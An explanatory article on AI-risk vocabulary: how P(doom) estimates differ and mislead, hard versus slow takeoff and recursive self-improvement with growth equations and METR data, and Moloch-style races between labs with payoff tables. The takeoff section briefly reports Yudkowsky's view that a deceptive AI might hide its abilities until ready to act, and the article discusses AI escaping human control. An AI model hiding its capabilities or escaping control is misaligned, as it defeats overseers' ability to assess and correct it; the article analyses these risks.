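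The number also depends on the deadline. Some people mean the next five or ten years, some mean this century, and some mean ever. Hubinger's deadline was the next decade, which runs to September 2036. Eight days later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then described his figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". The mistake is understandable, because Coxon had written "the end of the decade", which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) also took to mean 2030.

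If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of surviving the first four would be 0.9 to the power 0.4, or about 96%. The risk by 2030 would be about 4%, less than half the figure Shendruk attributed to Hubinger. If the risk starts low and grows, as Hubinger's remark about existing models suggests, the risk by 2030 would be even lower.

The last source of confusion is whether the speaker assumes that AGI arrives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by a certain date and a 30% chance of doom if it arrives, and ignores the possibility of doom from weaker AI. The overall probability is:

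P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI) = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

This person can honestly give either the conditional figure, 30%, or the overall figure, 18%. A listener who mistakes 18% for the conditional figure and multiplies by 60% again will get about 11%. As with the dam in Carlsmith's example, the overall figure rises when the first event becomes likelier. If the person comes to think AGI by that date is 90% likely, it goes from 18% to 27%.

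A p(doom) estimate also depends on what governments and companies do, and speakers often leave this condition out. For example, a forecaster might think the risk is 5% if governments restrict the most dangerous research and 50% if they don't, and be 80% confident that they will. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, which is 14%. A minister who hears "14%" and decides that restrictions are unnecessary has misread her, since the figure is that low only because she expects restrictions.

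### What well-known estimates mean

In April 2023, Christiano published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes, which differ in ways a single figure would hide. He gave about 20% for an AI takeover, about 20% for the death of most or all people, and about 50% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. These outcomes overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added, and all three estimates assume that people build powerful AI. The following month, The Independent's headline gave a 50% chance of "doom", but 20% would have been just as accurate.

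Hinton has given two numbers for a different reason. In June 2024 he said that his independent impression was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10% to 20% once he took account of other people's views. A thoughtful person may well move towards well-informed colleagues who disagree, but anyone who averages experts' estimates should ask for the independent ones. Suppose nine experts say 10% and a tenth privately thinks 60%. The average of their independent estimates is 15%. If the tenth expert sees the others' answers first and says 20%, the average drops to 11%, because the majority's opinion is counted both in their own answers and in the tenth expert's.

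Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, puts the risk at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. This corresponds to the 30% in the example above. A person who accepts Irving's figure and thinks superintelligence is only 40% likely by some date should put the risk by that date at 20%.

In July 2023, Bengio told ABC News that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, and he gave some of the estimates behind that figure. They included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI or people using it would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so some other factor must have lowered the result. He may have thought that some of these attacks would fail. Because he gave these estimates, critics can dispute each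 one separately, and readers today can see that the first has probably gone up.

Amodei's figure is vaguer. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction. Lists of P(doom) values put his figure next to Hubinger's, which concerns the death of all humans within ten years, and the 99.99% that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given, as if all three had answered the same question.

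### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys remove some of this ambiguity because everyone answers the same question. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists in AI, other catastrophic risks and forecasting to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Shendruk reports that answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk generally had the highest median estimate, at 4.75%.

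A 2023 survey asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. A few high answers can raise the mean this far above the median, as they would if five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because its respondents had not seen the last three years of progress. Its report also warned that experts in a subject often forecast it badly.

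In 2026 MIT and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts that covered a much shorter period and used a lower threshold. The experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if companies continue on their present path. A chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) shows 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information, the lowest category. These are not estimates of extinction, and they cannot be added together because a single disaster could belong to more than one category.

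The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) uses AI forecasters instead of human experts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on what makes forecasters accurate, is one of the people behind it. AIRO's questions cover disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

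AIRO's design partly addresses the complaint that nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Smaller disasters happen more often, so people can check forecasts of them and use the results to judge the method. But, as with the refugee forecasts, a good record may not carry over to a different kind of event, and an AI that escapes human control may have little in common with smaller accidents.

Hubinger and the AIRO forecasters disagree. If everyone died by 2036, more than a billion people would have died before 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must give the AIRO event a probability above 10%, at least twice the AI forecasters' estimate. The MIT and Queensland figures are consistent with either estimate, because catastrophic harm can involve far fewer than a billion deaths.

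### Arguments against giving a number

The most common objection to P(doom) is that the number has no basis. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special "knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Rain forecasts rely on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but no such record exists for extinction. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch.

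Hinton agrees with part of this. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A Bayesian can answer that a credence doesn't need a record of past cases, and that it is reasonable to estimate the chances of unprecedented events, such as a first war between two countries. This is a reason to allow people their own credences, but it gives others little reason to adopt them. Hubinger's 10% is good evidence of what a well-informed insider believes, but people who heard it as a measurement, like the failure rate of an engine, gave it more authority than it had.

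In 2008, before the term "P(doom)" became popular, Yudkowsky advised against using non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". He has since suggested that people who want to compare views should ask each other for the smallest policy that would be enough to prevent extinction. Several LessWrong users found this question no easier to answer, since it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy or whether cutting the risk to 10% would count as preventing extinction. Shendruk's table of famous estimates nevertheless lists Yudkowsky's P(doom) as above 95%.

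Isaac King, writing on LessWrong at the start of 2024, thought that the term "P(doom)" was bad for persuasion. He described his argument as speculation, based on many disputes on Twitter. Opponents would say that the number was made up, and the conversation would become an argument about probability theory. He thought that explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone both seem odd to most people, so a listener who hears both at once may reject both. King pointed out that campaigners against climate change and nuclear war had mostly left their probability estimates in academic work. He also thought that P(doom) had become a way to signal group membership. He recommended ordinary language, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

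In September 2026, Coxon accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", almost exactly the wording King had recommended, though nothing suggests that he took it from King. The enormous audience for Coxon's post seems to support King's advice, but Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it in a reply that contained the number. Because the phrase and the number spread together, it is impossible to tell from this episode which of them alarmed people.

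Harford argues that even an accurate number may be of little use. He recalls a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's total demand for computing power. Their forecast could have been right and still have misled the company, because they hadn't considered that people would want this power in laptops and game consoles. In the same way, knowing that the risk of doom is 10% doesn't help anyone decide what to prevent. Governments should control access to models and laboratory supplies if the main danger is terrorists using AI to design a virus, but restrict how far AI may improve itself if the main danger is AI systems escaping human control.

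### Arguments for giving a number

Those who defend the number reply that the alternatives are worse. An AI researcher who says that the risk is "high" may mean 2% or 80%. Some researchers who seem cheerful and rarely mention the subject reveal, when asked for a figure, that they think humanity will probably not survive. King's complaint about ambiguity also applies to "I'm worried about AI", which is just as unclear about the outcome and the deadline. Critics of the number have a good reply to this last point, which is that listeners will ask what "worried" means because it is obviously vague, but may not ask about "40%" because it sounds precise.

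Even a rough figure can show where a disagreement lies. The host of the interview show Doom Debates asks every guest for their P(doom), and defends the question although he accepts many of the criticisms of it. He cares little whether a guest says 30% or 70%. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the idea of such a probability or give a figure far below 10%, and their views on policy often follow from that. In one of his debates, Tegmark said above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said below 0.1%, which largely explained why they wanted different laws.

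Comparing estimates of P(doom) is more useful when the term is precisely defined. One participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament later wrote that arguing about a well-defined version was frustrating but informative. Participants disagreed mainly about whether AI would transform the world at all this century, and much less about whether transformative AI would be dangerous.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defends the term because it is catchy, and he thinks people would otherwise ignore existential risk altogether. Critics answer that other catchy ideas, such as charts of how fast AI is improving, also get people's attention and give them something more definite to discuss.

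The most practical argument is that a small risk of an enormous loss can justify a lot of spending, and economists have reached this conclusion with formal models. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A safety programme that cost $100 billion and cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would prevent 8 million expected deaths at $12,500 each, which is extremely cheap by the standards of public health in rich countries.

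The calculation also depends on a second uncertain number, how much the programme reduces the risk. If the programme achieves nothing, the money is wasted however large the risk. But the conclusion doesn't require a high P(doom). The AI scientist Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, has put his below 0.01%. At 0.01%, the same programme would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at $1.25 million each, still well below the roughly $10 million at which American regulators value a life saved. At one in a million, the cost would be $125 million each, and the programme would be a poor use of money. The difference between 1% and one in a million therefore matters much more for this decision than the difference between 10% and 30%.

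## FOOM, hard takeoff and timelines

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Rationalist writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it is sudden and "soft" or "slow" if it is gradual. FOOM is their word for the extreme case, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, so they concern the start of a takeoff, not its speed. People outside the community often confuse timelines with takeoff speed.

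### The intelligence explosion

The idea is older than the rationalist community. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published a paper whose central passage appears in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. You On AI's *Intelligence Explosion*, an entry in an online guide, treats the whole field of AI alignment as an attempt to meet that condition.

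Good's argument did not include a date. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave one in "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), where he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards.

Yudkowsky named his mailing list SL4 after the highest level of a scale he had devised to rank how strange a future people could calmly discuss. In the early 2000s, its members argued about whether AI takeoff would be hard or soft. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a mind going from human-level intelligence or below to superintelligence within hours or days.

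### The debate of 2008

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson opened with a thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He noted that tools have always helped improve other tools, but that at most three bursts of mutual improvement had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

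The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team devoted to this. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team never came close to displacing anyone, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed if investors would be right to doubt his hypothetical company, UberTool.

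Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project wasn't recursive enough. A mouse makes an engineer quicker at some tasks but leaves the engineer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that improves its own intelligence also gets better at making further improvements. He thought farming and industry set too low a standard, so he used older precedents, most often the human brain, which let one species of ape dominate the planet. He also said Hanson had left out "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept.

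Hanson listed over a dozen factors that affect whether one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. Two of them matter most for AI. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if competitors can learn from each other's work. The first living things seem to have eliminated every rival form of life, but the gains from farming and industry spread because people could copy their neighbours.

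Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right. General systems trained on huge amounts of text overtook hand-built knowledge bases such as Cyc, which Hanson had praised in the debate. But several companies have built systems with similar abilities within months of one another, as Hanson's argument about copying would suggest. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely.

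### A growth law for self-improvement

Much of the dispute over recursion comes down to how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple equation makes the question precise:

dI/dt = kI^r

*I* is an AI's ability to do AI research, and dI/dt is how fast that ability grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If *r* is 2, it improves four times as fast.

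If *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, then *r* = 1 gives I = e^(0.5t), where *t* is the time in years. With *r* = 2, the solution is I = 1 / (1 − 0.5t), whose denominator reaches zero at two years. The table includes a weaker feedback, *r* = 0.5, for comparison.

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
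| 1.75 years | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |

With *r* = 0.5 each doubling takes longer than the last. With *r* = 1 each takes about 1.4 years, however able the AI already is. With *r* = 2 the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in this case the equation must stop applying before two years are up, when chips, energy or something else runs short.

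FOOM needs *r* well above 1. At *r* = 1.1, *I* also goes to infinity, but only after twenty years. After two years it is 2.9, compared with 2.7 under ordinary exponential growth, and someone looking at two years of noisy data could not tell the two apart.

Bostrom used a similar idea in *Superintelligence*, where an AI's rate of improvement is the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). If the AI supplies the effort and the difficulty stays constant, *r* is 1. If the difficulty also falls in proportion as the AI gets better, *r* is 2. In practice the difficulty may well rise, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that runaway growth requires each gain in research ability to bring enough extra productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty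 of further progress. On this account the danger point depends on the whole research process, not on the AI reaching a particular level of intelligence.

### Slow takeoff

Writers have measured the speed of a takeoff in several ways. Bostrom measured it in calendar time. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

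In 2018 Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, faster than almost any country has ever sustained, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a huge upheaval. He expected a slow takeoff because, he argued, people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy.

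*a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could feel. Suppose AI can do any human job, human output is constant at 100, and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 100, total output is 200. A year later the total is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI matched human output, AI output was only about 1. The total therefore grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years, and ordinary economic growth would push it past a full doubling. The takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, although AI went from 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

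*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using economic output as a measure at all, because humanity might lose control of AI before economic growth looks unusual.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over these questions in late 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economy for years, since governments can delay products such as self-driving cars, but that an AI could destroy the world without their approval. He also thought a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. He doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth, because the number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees with little effect, then quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans,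 who went on to build nuclear weapons.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had never been selecting for science or technology. Similarly, a company that forgot to have a sales department would see its sales jump when it opened one. But companies rarely forget such things, and AI developers are working hard to make their products useful. He also argued that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. His confidence was limited, and he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

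Scott Alexander adds an example that makes the two views easier to reconcile. In it, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes. In the equation, *r* is 1 throughout, so there is no FOOM, but to most people it would look like one.

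The speed of takeoff affects what people should do now. If it is slow, there will be time to test weaker AIs and win governments' support, but many competing companies and countries will shape the outcome. If it is fast, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first AI to take off will almost entirely determine the outcome.

### Is AI progress exponential or explosive?

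METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measurements of their progress. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes on half its attempts, measured by the hours a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

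This is extremely fast, but a constant doubling time corresponds to *r* = 1. FOOM would appear as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time.

The doubling time has become shorter since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at about 196 days (6.5 months) over the whole period and 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. Believers in FOOM can point to the fall from 6.5 to 4.3 to 3.6 months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, a training method to which companies had only recently begun to give much computing power. The post already put the pace at about tenfold a year and expected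 it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. The November figure of 3.6 months also works out to about tenfold a year, so the pace had neither slowed nor exploded by then.

METR's time horizon measurements are more reliable for the trend than for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

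The time horizon also differs from *I* in the equation. It covers mainly software tasks with clear success criteria, and a model that finishes longer tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. METR therefore examined Anthropic's research directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

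Some forecasters greatly shortened their timelines in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had earlier given less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive forecast, to AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AIs and keep the best researchers in the world. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

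Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the same evidence to update strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was already much better at research than he had realised, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to make progress accelerate even if computing power stays fixed, and he thought it could go either way. He added that full automation would speed up AI progress two or three times even without an explosion, and wrote that "we can't handle that".

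### The case for bottlenecks

Sceptics of FOOM think that something other than intelligence will limit the pace of self-improvement, most obviously computing power and the time experiments take. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments on expensive chips. An AI that does the thinking and programming instantly cuts the project to five weeks. Greater intelligence can't shorten it further unless it also makes the experiments faster or fewer. Physical work imposes a similar limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that tasks such as making better chips will dampen self-improvement, although it says that fully autonomous self-improvement could in principle lead to faster-than-exponential growth.

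Another candidate is judgement. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers, mostly from 2026, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). They found that self-improvement works best where a machine can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. Nearly all the papers describe systems that are improved against a fixed standard, with people still auditing the results. Very few describe a system that can change its own definition of "better", which open-ended self-improvement requires. METR's November tests are further evidence. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

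A third limit is the gap between benchmarks and actual use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared popular extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. If task length in real work grew as fast as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, because task length in OpenAI's work rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

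The usual reply is that these limits are real but not strict, since an AI that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed at Anthropic already rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra research labour achieves little unless computing power grows faster too. He grants that shortages of computing power may slow progress later, which he has always thought the most plausible version of the objection.

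Yudkowsky gave a more radical reply in his 2013 report on the economics of an intelligence explosion, which opens with Good's 1965 passage. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months. He asked whether it would still take 18 months if the researchers thought a million times faster than people do. Such minds would experience as much time in 20.9 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. The example shows that the 18 months depended on human speed, but not how much of that time went on thinking. If 90% did and the rest went on building and testing, a million-fold speed-up in thinking would cut the 18 months to about 1.8 months.

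### Which words the labs and governments took up

The rationalist blog Slate Star Codex brought "hard takeoff" into an early argument at OpenAI about whether to share its research. In December 2015 the blog published "Should AI Be Open?", which questioned OpenAI's plan to do so. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, responded to the post on 2 January 2016 in an email to Elon Musk and others, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that the article "is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario" and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

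OpenAI used the community's vocabulary publicly in February 2023, when Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", partly because an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that a newly invented AI could use at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of this argument by two writers outside OpenAI, adds that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it. The argument gives a company a reason to hurry, but it weakens if AI companies buy chips as fast as factories can make them.

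In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", and called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He was describing chatbots and coding tools that had been spreading for years, which is not what people on the SL4 mailing list meant by a hard takeoff.

"Recursive self-improvement" also entered the safety frameworks in which labs list the abilities that would require extra precautions. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the highest threshold for AI self-improvement was a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". One sign would be achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Other labs set thresholds for the same danger in plainer terms. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 covered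 AI that substantially accelerates AI development, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. In March 2025 Anthropic set its highest threshold for automated research at "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which it explained as two years of average progress in one. METR's estimate puts Anthropic close to that pace, though METR measured it differently and Anthropic has revised its policy since.

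The thresholds are the most useful result of this vocabulary because they turned a debate about overnight intelligence explosions into a list of quantities that a company can try to measure. The frameworks also broadened the idea of self-improvement, which early writers often pictured as an AI rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process as one that may involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that does most of the work with little human direction. Journalists still tend towards the older picture. Scribner described recursive self-improvement for Axios as an AI that builds "supercharged versions of itself before humans can understand it".

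Governments have been slower to adopt these terms. Axios reported the finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review written for governments, that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That finding is about control, not the speed of progress. In Congress, Lieu and Cruz spoke of kill switches and weapons, while Sanders's bill used the term "superintelligence", which is the end point of a takeoff.

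"FOOM" did not spread beyond rationalist circles the way "timelines" and "recursive self-improvement" did. The word imitates the sound of something going up in flames, and newcomers can't easily guess what it means. On the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, one reader assumed it was an acronym and asked what it stood for. "Timelines" is an ordinary word and "recursive self-improvement" is descriptive, so a company can use either in a policy document without sounding odd. They are also more useful there, because a lab can hold a view on timelines or test for self-improvement without deciding whether FOOM will happen.

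### How "slow takeoff" came to sound safe

"Slow takeoff" did spread beyond rationalists, but it now misleads people. For years the LessWrong writer Raemon assumed that it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon explains that Christiano's followers mean a smooth takeoff, in which AI grows steadily more useful with no sudden jump. A smooth takeoff could well reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one, because AI helps to develop better AI throughout, not only at the end. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and predicted that policymakers who heard "slow" would confuse how smooth the takeoff is with when it happens.

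Scott Alexander had used the term "slow takeoff" himself, but came to think it a misnomer when he reviewed an earlier forecast by Davidson. In that forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and about one more year to become significantly superhuman. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this to the side of Mount Everest, which slopes continuously but which nobody would want to ski down.

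Differing definitions add to the confusion. A four-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, which reserves "slow" for decades or centuries, but it may be slow by Christiano's economic test. Suppose one adviser tells a minister to expect human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence by 2031, while another expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence two weeks later. In the rationalists' vocabulary, the first adviser has short timelines and predicts a slow takeoff. A minister who remembers only the word "slow" will think the first adviser's warning is less urgent, although it describes an upheaval that begins next year.

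## Moloch and the race between AI developers

People who fear a fast takeoff sometimes hurry towards it anyway, because they expect their rivals to go ahead without them. Rationalists call this a multipolar trap, a competition in which each party gains by sacrificing something they all value, so they all end up worse off. They call the force behind such traps Moloch, after the god to whom people sacrificed their children in the Hebrew Bible. Scott Alexander gave the word this meaning in 2014, and others have since applied it to cryptocurrency, advertising and AI companies.

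### Alexander's essay

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* appeared on Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He took the image from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), in which Moloch is a monster made of factories, banks and governments. Alexander read the monster as an answer to the question of who keeps the present system going if everyone hates it. His own view is that nobody does, because people respond to the incentives in front of them and together produce a world that none of them chose. He found it useful to imagine the system as an agent because doing so makes plain "the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

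One of his examples is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the rules but obey them because each expects the others to enforce them.

Another example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but a farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, while the other 999 farmers lose $1 each. Every farmer therefore has a reason to switch off, whatever the rest are doing. Once more than 300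 have done so, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone used filters. The farmers sign a pact to use filters again, but one stays out and earns $999, and the pact falls apart.

Alexander drew a general principle from fourteen such cases. In a competition for one thing, X, someone gets the chance to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X", as quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest either copy them or die out. Eventually the competitors are in about the same relative positions as before, but the other value is gone.

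Alexander then asked why life isn't already as bad as competition could make it, and found four reasons. Sometimes there are resources to spare, as in his example of rats newly arrived on an island full of food, which have time for art. Physical limits also restrain competition, since even the most cruel slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. In some cases competitors can win only by giving people what they want, as shops usually must. Finally, people can coordinate, using laws, treaties or customs to punish anyone who sacrifices a shared value. Only coordination gave Alexander much hope, because he expected technology to weaken the other three. Machines don't need sleep, for example, and more persuasive advertising can win customers without serving them any better.

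A government can coordinate its people but still has to compete with other governments, so Alexander's remedy goes much further. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he wrote that "the opposite of a trap is a garden" and that the only way to save human values from competition is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe". The Gardener would be a superintelligence that shares human values and has no rivals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had convinced Alexander that people could build one.

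### Two labs and two games

How hard it is to escape a trap depends on the payoffs. Suppose two AI labs are racing to build a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can work carefully or quickly. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one works quickly, it has a 90% chance. A careful lab never causes a catastrophe, but a fast one has a 20% chance of causing one, which would leave both labs with nothing.

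If only one lab chooses speed, its expected payoff is 100 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 72. If both do, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and each lab's expected payoff is half of 64, or 32. The table gives Lab A's expected payoff first and Lab B's second.

| Risk of 20% | Lab B: care | Lab B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: care** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **Lab A: speed** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

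This is a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by choosing speed, both if Lab B is careful (72 against 50) and if Lab B is fast (32 against 8). The same is true for Lab B, so both choose speed and get 32 each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a lab does better with speed even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. For both labs to choose care, someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 24 for choosing speed would make care the better choice whatever the other lab does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 48.

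Now suppose the risk from each fast lab is 50% and everything else stays the same.

| Risk of 50% | Lab B: care | Lab B: speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: care** | 50, 50 | 5, 45 |
| **Lab A: speed** | 45, 5 | 12.5, 12.5 |

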